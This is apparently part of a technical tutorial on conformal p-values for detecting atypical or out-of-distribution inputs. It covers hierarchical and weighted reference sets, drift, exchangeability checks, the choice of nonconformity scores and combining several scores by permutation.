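The selective labelling slightly disturbs exchangeability. The proof accounts for this by adding $1/(n_0+1)$ to the false-alarm bound, and it requires at most $\alpha(n+1)$ labelled cases. With 50 labels and a threshold of 0.02, that means at least 2,499 reference cases. On one of the tabular data sets, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target even with more labels than the proof allows.

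### Several measurements from one patient

Reference cases can all be genuine and still not be exchangeable with the new one. Suppose a laboratory has 10 images from each of 10 patients and, in the extreme case, all images from the same patient get the same score. The 100 images then provide only 10 independent scores. An image from an eleventh patient has the highest score one time in eleven. When it does, its p-value is 1/101, so a threshold of 0.01 gives a false-alarm rate of 9%.

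Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, replace ordinary exchangeability with a hierarchical kind: the groups are exchangeable with one another, and so are the cases within each group. They then give every group the same total weight, however many cases it has. They use these weights to predict outcomes, but the same weights give a p-value. With $K$ patients, $N_k$ reference images from patient $k$ and scores $S_{k,i}$, it is

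$$p = \frac{1}{K+1}\left(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\#\{i \le N_k : S_{k,i} \ge S_{\text{new}}\}}{N_k}\right).$$

In the example the lowest possible p-value is now 1/11, so the laboratory can't call anything atypical at the 0.05 level until it has images from 19 patients. More images of the same ten patients would not lower that minimum. A cruder method is to keep one randomly chosen image per patient and use the ordinary formula. This gives the same minimum but discards most of the data.

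All this assumes that the new image comes from a new patient. If the patient already has many images, the laboratory can compare the new one with those alone. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) treats this as a separate task, for which using one subject's data is valid. The two comparisons can give different results, because an image may be typical for the hospital but very unusual for the patient.

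The intermediate situation is a new group, such as a patient or hospital, with only a few earlier cases. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses half of those cases to adjust the score to the new group and adds the rest to the reference cases. The equal weights depend on each group's full size, which isn't yet known for the new group, so the method uses the size of a randomly chosen larger group and drops that group from the comparison. This requires a group's size to be unrelated to its other characteristics, so the method would be unsafe if sicker patients had more images taken.

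### Drift over time

When conditions change gradually, there may be no clean break between old and current reference cases. The user can then keep them all and give older ones less weight. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, use a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each past score:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \mathbf{1}\{S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

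They take over a bound that holds without exchangeability, for weights fixed in advance. The false-alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i d_i}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i},$$

where $d_i$ measures how much the probabilities for the whole sequence of scores change if the new score trades places with the $i$-th. It is zero for exchangeable scores. The bound favours low weights for past cases that differ from the new one, but low weights also raise the smallest possible p-value. If each weight is 0.99 times the next more recent one, the weights of a long series add up to about 100 and the floor is about 0.01. With a factor of 0.9 they add up to 10, and the floor is 0.09.

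The most recent cases are not always the most similar. A machine that runs in cycles may resemble its state one cycle ago more than its state a minute ago. Martinez Gil and colleagues therefore learn the weights, choosing those that would have spread past p-values as evenly as possible between 0 and 1. In a periodic signal, the learned weights were high for past errors from similar parts of the cycle.

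Updating the reference set to follow gradual drift makes the drift look normal. If a microscope lamp fails slowly enough, the reference images dim along with the new ones, and no single image looks atypical. A fixed set of old reference images would reveal the fault, but it would also cause false alarms about harmless changes.

### A known change in the mix of inputs

Sometimes the user knows what has changed and knows that it is harmless. Suppose the laboratory's reference images came from a process that gives 60% single cells and 40% clumps, and a new way of preparing slides gives 90% and 10%. Each kind of image looks the same as before. The laboratory can correct for the new mix by weighting each case by

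$$w(x) = \frac{\text{how common } x \text{ is in the new mix}}{\text{how common } x \text{ is in the reference mix}},$$

which is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for single cells and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for clumps. The weighted p-value, in the form given by Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, is

$$p_w = \frac{w(X_{n+1}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\mathbf{1}\{S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{w(X_{n+1}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)}.$$

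For the single cell with a score of 6 in the first table, the numerator is 1.5 + 24 × 0.25 = 7.5 and the denominator is 1.5 + 59 × 1.5 + 40 × 0.25 = 100. The p-value falls from 0.25 to 0.075 because the high-scoring clumps are rarer in the new mix. It is still well above the 0.017 for single cells alone because the image is being compared with the whole mix.

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, give the example of a bank that builds a reference panel of normal transactions and adds extra female customers to balance it. The bank set the sampling rates itself, so it knows the weights exactly. In their simulations with known weights, the share of false alarms among the flagged cases stayed within its limit.

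Weighting requires every kind of input in the new mix to occur in the reference mix too, because weights can't make up for missing reference cases. The guarantee also assumes the true weights, which users often have to estimate. *Understanding Conformal Inference*, a guide to Hennhöfer and colleagues' nonconform software, lists estimation error as a main limitation, especially when inputs have many features or data are scarce.

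Unequal weights also reduce the information in the sample. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which is about 72 for the 99 weighted images. Hennhöfer and Preisach caution that this number doesn't reflect which cases have the most weight. If a few heavily weighted cases have very high scores, they can keep every p-value large. The lowest possible p-value also depends on the new case, whose own weight is always in the numerator. Here the minimum is 0.015 for a single cell and 0.0025 for a clump.

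The user also has to decide which changes count as harmless. If *S. aureus* makes up a tenth of the new images, and the laboratory estimates weights from everything visible in them, the correction may treat the foreign cells as part of the new mix. Jin and Candès describe a safer version in which the weights depend only on chosen features. For instance, the laboratory could let the proportion of clumps change and still test whether each single cell or clump looks typical of its kind.

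### Checking the reference data

The user can check for some of these problems with a permutation test before any new case arrives. The user sorts the reference scores by when the cases were collected and computes a statistic that depends on the order, such as the difference between the average scores of the first and second halves. Random shuffles of the scores then give a p-value, as described earlier.

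MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, includes such tests. MAPIE's *Permutation test for exchangeability* demonstrates them on 500 artificial cases. In one version the cases are exchangeable, and in the other every outcome in the second half is 0.8 higher, which is eight times the standard deviation of the noise. With up to 200 shuffles and a threshold of 0.1, all four tests flagged the shifted data and none flagged the exchangeable data. Three of the tests can stop early once the result is clear, and in five of their six runs they stopped after 101 shuffles. A shift this large is easy to detect, so the example doesn't show how sensitive the tests are.

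The cases must be in their original order. MAPIE's *Exchangeability testing on a fixed dataset* points out that shuffling the data makes them exchangeable and hides any shift. Many data pipelines shuffle by default before splitting off the held-out cases, so the user may need to recover the original dates.

A test for drift can miss dependence within patients, particularly if images from different patients alternate. To detect this dependence, the laboratory can use the spread between the patients' average scores as the statistic and shuffle the images among the patients. If the real spread is larger than nearly all the spreads from the shuffled data, the patients differ and the images need the group weights described above.

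Passing these checks does not prove exchangeability. MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing* advises users to keep monitoring, because a test can find no violation and still miss some kinds of shift. A check on the reference data also can't show that the next case will come from the same source.

### When the training data are out of reach

A large language model's training corpus may be too vast to characterize, and the developer may not disclose it. A user then can't hold out part of the corpus or confirm that a given text was not in it. Reference texts from the corpus could make new texts look stranger than they are, just as training images do.

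However, the split procedure needs only suitable reference cases, not the training data. A company that runs a customer-service assistant could use recent requests from its own customers, provided the developer has not trained on them. As before, the company should weight the requests by customer, since one person may send hundreds, and have someone check the highest-scoring ones for abuse. Martinez Gil and colleagues do something similar with forecasting models that other people have trained on large collections of time series. They use the model's own recent errors on the signal they monitor as reference cases, so they don't need access to the training data.

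A low p-value then means that a request is unusual for this company's customers, though the training corpus may contain thousands of similar texts. The company could instead compare the request with the questions it used to test the assistant before release. A low p-value would then indicate that the measured accuracy may not apply to the new request, which may be more useful to know than whether the request resembles a corpus nobody can inspect.

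## Choosing the nonconformity score

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score the user fixes in advance, so the reason to prefer one score to another is power. A laboratory that scores cells by length will catch a foreign species with unusually long cells, but if the foreign cells are only as long as those of *E. coli*, the laboratory will flag them no more often than it flags *E. coli* itself.

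### Five families of scores

Most scores start from a list of numbers $x$ that describes the case. For a cell image, these can be the pixel values, measurements such as length and area, or the numbers, called features, that a late layer of a neural network computes from the image.

| Score | Formula | A foreign case it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | $\lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert$, with $x_{(k)}$ the $k$-th nearest training case | One that resembles a few mislabelled training cases |
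| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | $(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$ | One in the gap between two clusters |
| Negative log density | $-\log p(x)$ | One in a small region of very high density |
| Reconstruction error | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ | An extreme one that the model still reconstructs well |
| One-class classifier | for example $\lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2$ | One that the network places near the centre $c$ |

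The nearest-neighbour distance requires no assumptions about the shape of the data. With $k = 1$, a single mislabelled training image is enough to make similar images look ordinary, so people often use a larger $k$.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the average $\mu$ of the training cases and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the density $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the negative log density is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. The two scores then rank cases in the same order and give the same p-values.

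To compute a reconstruction error, the user compresses the case, restores it and measures how far the result is from the original. Principal component analysis compresses the case by keeping only the few directions in which the training data vary most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $P$ and the training mean as $\mu$, the restored case is $\hat{x} = PP^\top(x-\mu) + \mu$. A neural network can compress the case instead.

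One-class classifiers learn a boundary around the training cases. A one-class support-vector machine scores a case by how far outside this boundary it falls. Deep SVDD trains a network $\phi$ to map the training cases close to a centre $c$. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that such methods estimate where familiar cases can occur, not how common they are there. Knowing where they can occur is enough if no foreign case falls inside the boundary.

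### Ordinary features in an unusual combination

Suppose a laboratory measures the length and area of each cell and standardises both, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Long cells usually have a large area, and the correlation is 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a cell with length $x_1$ and area $x_2$ is then

$$d^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}.$$

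A long cell with a large area, at (1.5, 1.5), has a squared distance of 0.45/0.19 = 2.4, while a long cell with a small area, at (1.5, −1.5), has one of 8.55/0.19 = 45. A test of length alone or area alone would pass both cells, since 13% of values in a normal distribution are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average. If the two measurements are jointly normal, about 31% of typical cells have a squared distance above 2.4, but only about one in six billion has one above 45.

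The same distance can be written as a sum over the directions $v_i$ in which the data vary independently, each with its own variance $\lambda_i$:

$$d^2 = \sum_i \frac{\left((x-\mu)^\top v_i\right)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Here, the variance is 1.9 in the direction where length and area rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Both cells have a squared ordinary distance of 4.5 from the average. Dividing 4.5 by 1.9 gives 2.4, and dividing it by 0.1 gives 45.

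If the laboratory keeps only the main direction, the reconstruction error is 4.5 for the strange cell and 0 for the ordinary one. But it is also 0 for a very large cell at (10, 10), whose squared Mahalanobis distance is 105. The Mahalanobis distance fails when the training cases form clusters. If a measurement is close to −5 for one species and close to 5 for another, a foreign cell at 0 is exactly average and gets the lowest possible score. Both the nearest-neighbour distance and the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest species average would give it a high score.

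### High density does not make a case typical

Christopher Bishop proposed refusing low-density inputs to neural networks in 1994. In 2018, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this could fail badly with image models. They trained Glow, a model that assigns an exact density to every image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the negative log density in bits per pixel value, so a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, but photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

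A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits (MNIST), and two other kinds of model behaved the same way. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images, so the effect was not symmetric. If a conformal test used the CIFAR-10 model's negative log density as its score, most house numbers would look more typical than the reference images, and the test's power could be lower than its false-alarm rate.

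A case can have a high density without being typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, but it occurs only about three times in ten trillion. Any particular sequence with 75 heads is about 850 billion times less probable, but there are so many of these sequences that one of them comes up 9% of the time.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this as the explanation for the house numbers. In a standard normal distribution with $d$ dimensions, the density is highest at the average, but nearly all draws lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it. With 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 55, and a draw close to the average practically never occurs. They therefore used a two-sided score,

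$$s(x) = \left| -\log p(x) - H \right|,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training cases. This score is high when the density is unusually low or unusually high. For the standard normal distribution, it is 0 at a distance of $\sqrt{d}$ and $d/2$ at the average.

They applied the score to groups of images, which a later section covers. With the CIFAR-10 model and a false-alarm rate of 1%, their test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every group of ten. It failed when the model's densities for familiar and foreign images coincided. With a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of groups from another collection, NotMNIST, even with 25 images in a group. It flagged 99% of pairs when it used a different model trained on the same clothing images.

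Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that the source of the CIFAR-10 photographs would never produce a house number, so the true density of house numbers under that source should be zero and the model's estimate is wrong. A very small error is enough to make each foreign image more probable than each familiar one. Suppose there are a million equally probable familiar images and 10,000 equally probable foreign ones, and a model wrongly gives the foreign images 1% of the total probability. Each foreign image then has a probability of one in a million, and each familiar image has slightly less. The model would still generate familiar images 99% of the time, so its output would look fine.

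They also consider the usual definition of a typical set arbitrary. In the coin example, replacing one sequence with 75 heads in the set with the sequence with 100 heads would keep the set the same size and make it slightly more probable. However, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the failures are not conclusive evidence that a model is badly calibrated.

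The dispute matters less for choosing a score than it seems to, because Zhang and colleagues also expect the two-sided score to help, as a correction for the model's error. The two-sided score is worth using when the density comes from a model of high-dimensional data and foreign cases may be simpler than familiar ones, as blank or smooth images are. It isn't needed for a single measurement such as cell length, where the densest values are also the ones most cells have. Its drawback is that some of the permitted false alarms go to familiar cases with unusually high densities, which leaves less power to detect foreign cases with low densities.

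Other corrections replace one weakness with another. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several scores for a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the table shows two of them. Input complexity adjusts the density for how well a general image compressor can shrink the image. The numbers are AUROC values, which give the probability that a random foreign case scores higher than a random familiar one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

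| Foreign images | Negative log density | Input complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.165 | 0.932 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.630 | 0.629 |
| Photographs of scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.490 |

### Scores from a model's behaviour

A score can also measure how a model reacts when someone alters the input or the model itself. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, use equivariance, which means that transforming the input changes the output in a predictable way. For a transformation $g$ and a matching change $g'$ of the output, an equivariant model $M$ satisfies

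$$M(g(x)) = g'(M(x)).$$

A network usually learns this behaviour only for inputs like its training data, so the size of the deviation can serve as a nonconformity score. In their main experiment, Kaur and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the transformation they had applied to each image. Each transformation combined resizing, a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees and small shifts of the corners. The score was the squared error of the network's prediction, summed over five random transformations. They drew the transformations independently for every reference image and every new image, which keeps the scores exchangeable.

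The table gives the power when 10% of familiar images are flagged. The last column uses softmax confidence from an ordinary classifier as the score.

| Foreign images | One transformation | Five | Twenty | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84% | 94% | 97% | 56% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 56% | 64% | 68% | 66% |
| Other objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 44% | 49% | 51% | 51% |

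With five transformations, the AUROC was 0.957 for house numbers and 0.780 for CIFAR-100. Softmax confidence reached 0.831 on CIFAR-100, so the new score was clearly better for only some kinds of foreign image. On sound recordings, the average AUROC was 0.60 even with 20 transformations.

In another experiment, each method was trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, and the other nine were treated as foreign. The average AUROC was 0.91 for iDECODe, 0.65 for Deep SVDD and 0.59 for a one-class support-vector machine.

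The transformation has to suit the data. Bacteria lie on a slide at every angle, so a network can't work out how far someone has rotated an image of one. Its error would be large for familiar and unfamiliar cells alike, so the test would have little power.

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, alter the model instead of the input. They use two specialised medical language models, EYE-LLaMA for ophthalmology and MentaLLaMA for mental health. They hypothesise that such a model stores knowledge of its own field redundantly, so its answers there can withstand the loss of more neurons. They define dropout tolerance as the smallest share of a layer's neurons that must be switched off to change the answer. The nonconformity score is 1 minus this tolerance.

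To measure it, they listed the 30 most active neurons in a layer and switched them off five at a time. After each step, they used a separate language model to check whether the meaning of the answer had changed. They did this in layers 7, 15 and 22 and combined the three p-values (the next section covers such combinations). The foreign questions were about COVID-19 or came from general medical exams. For EYE-LLaMA, AUROC was 0.83 on the COVID-19 questions and 0.91 on the exam questions. For MentaLLaMA, it was 0.95 and 0.96. With layer 7 alone, EYE-LLaMA's AUROC was 0.77 and 0.83.

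The score has several weaknesses:

- It is undefined if the answer never changes. For EYE-LLaMA's reference questions, this happened 9% of the time in layer 7 and 44% in layer 22. Gupta and colleagues skipped such layers, and called a question familiar if no layer gave a p-value. Giving all unchanged answers the lowest score, for reference and new questions alike, would avoid the gap.
- Steps of five neurons produce many ties. In a check on layer 15, switching off ten neurons or fewer changed the answers to 59% of ophthalmology questions. If the reference questions behave the same way, a new question that takes ten neurons has a p-value of about 0.6 in that layer.
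- Answers to multiple-choice questions changed more easily than others. The exam questions were all multiple-choice, so the score may partly detect the format of a question and not its subject.
- For MentaLLaMA, the false-alarm rate exceeded the threshold at some of the higher thresholds. Gupta and colleagues suspect that their reference questions did not represent the training data well.

Gupta and colleagues' comparison of the p-value with the raw score is also puzzling. Converting a score to a p-value keeps cases in the same order, apart from ties, so both should have nearly the same AUROC. They do for iDECODe with one transformation, but for layer 7 of EYE-LLaMA and the COVID-19 questions, the paper reports 0.53 for the raw score and 0.77 for the p-value. Perhaps the two calculations handled the undefined scores differently.

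### The best score depends on the network

A score that works well on one network may work poorly on another, because the features differ. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on two kinds of image classifiers, convolutional networks trained from scratch and vision transformers pretrained on other images. They sorted collections of foreign images into near, middle and far by their similarity to the training images.

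On the convolutional networks, the best scores for near images used the classifier's raw scores $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$. One of them was the energy score,

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Unlike softmax confidence, energy depends on the level of the raw scores. In the earlier example, raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 gave the same confidence as −4, −9 and −10, but their energies are −6.0 and 4.0. Scores based on the geometry of the features did better as foreign images became less similar to the training images. On the transformers, reconstruction errors and related scores were among the best at every level of similarity.

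The ranking corresponded to how tightly the features clustered. In the convolutional networks, the features of each class had shrunk to a compact cluster that matched the weights of the classifier's last layer. The transformers' features were much less tightly clustered.

Rescaling the features before computing the Mahalanobis distance improved the results in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional networks and 61% on the transformers. The distance was still rarely among the best scores, except on models trained on the much larger ImageNet. Keeping only the main directions of variation improved the distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on the convolutional networks, probably because the formula divides by the variance and so magnifies noise in the minor directions. But discarding the minor direction in the example of length and area would hide the strange cell, which stands out only in that direction.

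Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network from the clustering alone, without any foreign images. When they moved from one convolutional design to another, the shortlist removed 55 to 80% of the excess error of the best single fixed score. On the transformers and on 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

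Simple scores based on a classifier's class probabilities were best at finding its mistakes on familiar images, on both kinds of network. A laboratory that wants to catch both mistakes and foreign images may therefore need two scores.

Li and colleagues object to using a classifier's confidence as a score, and they extend this objection to all scores that use the classifier's features. These features serve to separate the known classes, so they may leave out the differences that would reveal a case unlike the training set.

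### Scores trained with known outliers

Sometimes the user already has examples of foreign cases, such as a bank's records of past fraud or a hospital's scans of rare tumours. The user can then train a classifier to separate familiar from foreign cases and use its estimated probability of "foreign" as the score. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the reference cases are familiar ones that the classifier did not train on, and it doesn't require the foreign examples to be exchangeable with any other cases.

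The score may detect only the kinds of outlier in its training data. If a laboratory trains a classifier to separate *E. coli* from the round cells of *S. aureus*, it may accept *B. subtilis* as typical because it is rod-shaped like *E. coli*. Kaur and colleagues give an example with adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. One detector, based on Mahalanobis distances and trained on images from a single attack, had an AUROC of 0.999 on that attack but 0.78 on another. iDECODe reached 0.96 on the other attack without training on any attack. A second detector had an AUROC of only 0.16 on a repeated version of the attack it had trained on.

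Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, found that one-class classifiers, which ignore the known outliers, sometimes had more power than two-class ones, especially with many features and few outliers. They therefore adjust the ordinary p-value with a second one, which measures how well the new case fits the known outliers. They then recalibrate the result so that the false-alarm guarantee still holds. Their method can also choose automatically among many models.

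Choosing the score on separate data, before computing any p-values, avoids inflating the false-alarm rate. Liang and colleagues found that the rate is severely inflated if users instead try every model on the new cases and keep the one that flags the most. With 20 unrelated scores and a threshold of 0.05, for example, at least one would flag a typical case 64% of the time.

If no real outliers are available, the user can make artificial ones, for example by distorting familiar images. However, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that detectors trained on such images fail on some datasets of unfamiliar images. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) instead create outliers in feature space. They start from the mean of a class and move in a direction in which the features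 vary little, until the nonconformity score is between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores in a calibration set.

In the example of length and area, this would give points between about (0.55, −0.55) and (0.68, −0.68) if the data are normal. These points are hard to distinguish from real cases because each coordinate is close to average. Training the classifier to separate them from real cases improved its detection of foreign images similar to the training images. Because the calibration set influences the training, Karzanov and Detyniecki use a second calibration set to compute p-values.

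### A shift that leaves the p-values unchanged

A score that is theoretically ideal for prediction can still miss a very large change. *Conformal Blindness* (Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an example with an input $X$ and a numerical label $Y$, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, whose correlation is 0.5. Given an input $x$, the label is normal with mean $x/2$ and variance 3/4. The score measures how improbable the label is given the input, so a case is strange if its label is far from $x/2$.

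Now the average of $(X, Y)$ moves from (0, 0) to (20, 10), while the variances and the correlation stay the same. The average label for an input $x$ becomes

$$10 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - 20) = \tfrac{x}{2},$$

exactly as before. The scores therefore have the same distribution as before, and the p-values stay uniform. In a simulation with 10,000 cases before the change and 10,000 after it, the two sets formed completely separate clusters, yet the p-values showed nothing. A much smaller shift to (2, 2) was obvious, because it raises the average label for each input by 1. No method that monitors a stream of these p-values could detect the larger shift.

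Szabadváry replies that the larger shift doesn't harm the predictions. The prediction intervals remain valid and, on average, just as narrow, because the relationship between input and label has not changed. On this view, the test ignores only changes that don't affect prediction.

The reply is correct for this example, but the score there uses the true relationship, which holds for every input. A real model would have trained on inputs near 0, and what it learned might not apply near 20. The reply also doesn't help a user who wants to know whether the inputs have changed. The Mahalanobis distance would work much better for that, since the squared distance between the old and new averages is 400. Szabadváry notes that this score would also miss some changes, and that someone who knew it was being used might design a change to evade it.

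### No test has power against every alternative

Zhang and colleagues prove that practically any score for testing a single case has a blind spot, meaning a foreign distribution for which the test's power equals its false-alarm rate. This holds even if the score is based on perfect knowledge of the training distribution.

The proof relies on many different cases sharing the same score. A foreign distribution can give every score the same probability as the training distribution does, but divide that probability differently among the cases with that score. The test depends only on the score, so it flags cases from both distributions equally often.

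For example, let the training distribution be a two-dimensional standard normal, and let the score be the negative log density. The score then depends only on the distance from the centre. If we move every point to the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$ without changing its distance from the centre, the points form a line instead of a round cloud, but their scores have exactly the same distribution as before. The two-sided score also fails to detect the change, because it is calculated from the same density.

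The power can even be zero. Suppose a faulty camera keeps sending the same ordinary picture of an *E. coli* cell. If that picture passes the test once, it passes every time, although the source has changed. A test applied to the pictures as a group could detect the repetition.

More data don't remove the limitation entirely. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) cites Janssen's result that any test of whether a sample fits a given distribution has poor power against small departures from that distribution, except possibly in a finite number of directions.

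A user who can name the foreign distribution $q$ can do better. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio

$$s(x) = \log q(x) - \log p(x)$$

has the highest possible power against $q$ at any given false-alarm rate, though it may have little against other distributions. Most users can't write down $q$, but they can list the failures they expect and collect examples of each. The laboratory could leave one species at a time out of training and measure how often each candidate score flags it, then do the same with blurred and blank images. This would show the power against those particular failures, which may differ greatly from the power against a species that the laboratory has never seen.

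## Combining several scores in one permutation test

Every score misses some kinds of unusual case, so it can help to use several at once. In *Improved Riemannian Potato Field*, Hajhassani, Barthélemy and colleagues (2025) do this to discard short stretches of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings spoiled by a blink or a loose electrode. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A single score for all the electrodes can miss a fault in one of them because the others still look normal, sometimes even when there are only eight. Their method therefore computes several scores for each stretch, each covering a few electrodes and one frequency band, and combines them into one number.

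### The cost of separate tests

The simplest way to use several scores is to compute a p-value for each and flag the case if any p-value is low enough. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) describes such a filter, which accepts a case only if three detectors all accept it at a threshold of 5%. Each detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the overall rate is 14.3% if the detectors are independent and can be as high as 15% if they are not.

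The Bonferroni correction restores the guarantee by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of scores, $K$. Each score then causes false alarms at a rate of at most $\alpha/K$, so the total rate is at most $\alpha$, however the scores are related. The drawback is a loss of power. If two scores always agree, the second adds no information, but the correction still halves the false-alarm rate, making atypical cases harder to detect. The lowest possible p-value also rises from $1/(n+1)$ to $K/(n+1)$. With 24 scores, a laboratory would need 479 reference cases instead of 19 to flag any case at a threshold of 0.05.

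The user could also merge the scores into one before testing. Szabadváry found that one score completely missed the shift to (20, 10), but a weighted average of that score and one based on the Mahalanobis distance detected it. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, point out that when scores have very different scales, the larger ones can dominate a plain sum whether or not they are more informative. Replacing each score with its rank avoids this.

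### The procedure

Nonparametric combination, a method that Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, credit mainly to the statistician Fortunato Pesarin, combines ranks in this way. For one new case and $n$ reference cases, it has four steps:

1. Compute all $K$ scores for all $n+1$ cases. Let $S_{i,k}$ be the score of case $i$ on measure $k$.
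2. For each measure, rank the $n+1$ cases and give each one a partial p-value,
$$p_{i,k} = \frac{\#\{j \le n+1 : S_{j,k} \ge S_{i,k}\}}{n+1}.$$
3. Combine the partial p-values of each case with one function $f$, chosen in advance, into $Q_i = f(p_{i,1}, \ldots, p_{i,K})$, so that a higher $Q_i$ means a stranger case.
4. Compare the new case's combined value with all the others:
$$p = \frac{\#\{i \le n+1 : Q_i \ge Q_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

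Suppose a laboratory has 19 reference cells and two scores, one for a cell's shape and one for its texture. The new cell is the second strangest of the 20 cells on both scores, so its partial p-values are both 2/20 = 0.1. The laboratory multiplies the two p-values, and a smaller product means a stranger cell.

| Cell | Rank, shape | Rank, texture | Partial p-values | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
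| New cell | 2 | 2 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Reference cell A | 1 | 9 | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.023 |
| Reference cell B | 12 | 1 | 0.60, 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Reference cell C | 3 | 6 | 0.15, 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Reference cell D | 7 | 3 | 0.35, 0.15 | 0.053 |
| Reference cell E | 4 | 11 | 0.20, 0.55 | 0.110 |
| The other 14 | 5 to 20 | 4 to 20 | at least 0.25, at least 0.20 | 0.050 or more |

No other cell has two p-values whose product is as small as 0.01, so the combined p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. The Bonferroni correction gives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. With 19 reference cells and two scores, the Bonferroni-corrected p-value can't go below 0.1, even for a cell that ranks first on both scores.

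The product of 0.01 is not itself a p-value, because if the two scores are independent, a typical cell has a product of 0.01 or less about 5.6% of the time. If the two scores ranked all the cells identically, one reference cell would rank first on both, with a product of 0.0025, and the new cell would come second. Its combined p-value would be 0.1, the same as for either score alone. The procedure gives the right answer in both situations without requiring an estimate of how strongly the scores agree.

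### Why the false-alarm rate holds

The combined value $Q_i$ is also a nonconformity score. It depends on case $i$ and the pooled set of cases, but not on their order, because shuffling the list leaves every case's rank unchanged. It therefore meets the symmetry condition of the full procedure, so exchangeable cases have exchangeable combined values. The earlier counting proof then gives $P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$.

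The proof holds however the scores are related, because a permutation moves each case together with all its scores and so keeps any dependence between the scores intact. As Winkler and colleagues stress, this makes it safe to use combining functions originally derived for independent tests.

The textbook formulas for those functions don't offer the same protection when scores are dependent. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) warns that ignoring dependence often badly distorts the false-alarm rate. For example, at a threshold of 0.05, the usual formula for a product of independent p-values has a false-alarm rate of 9.3% with two identical scores and 21% with ten.

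The laboratory can fit all $K$ scores once, on a separate training part, and redo only the ranking for each new case. This satisfies the form of the symmetry condition in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025), which lets the score depend on the training part in any way, as long as it treats the reference cases and new cases alike. The laboratory could also fix the conversion to p-values on the training part, as Reehorst and Schniter do, and then apply the split procedure to the combined score.

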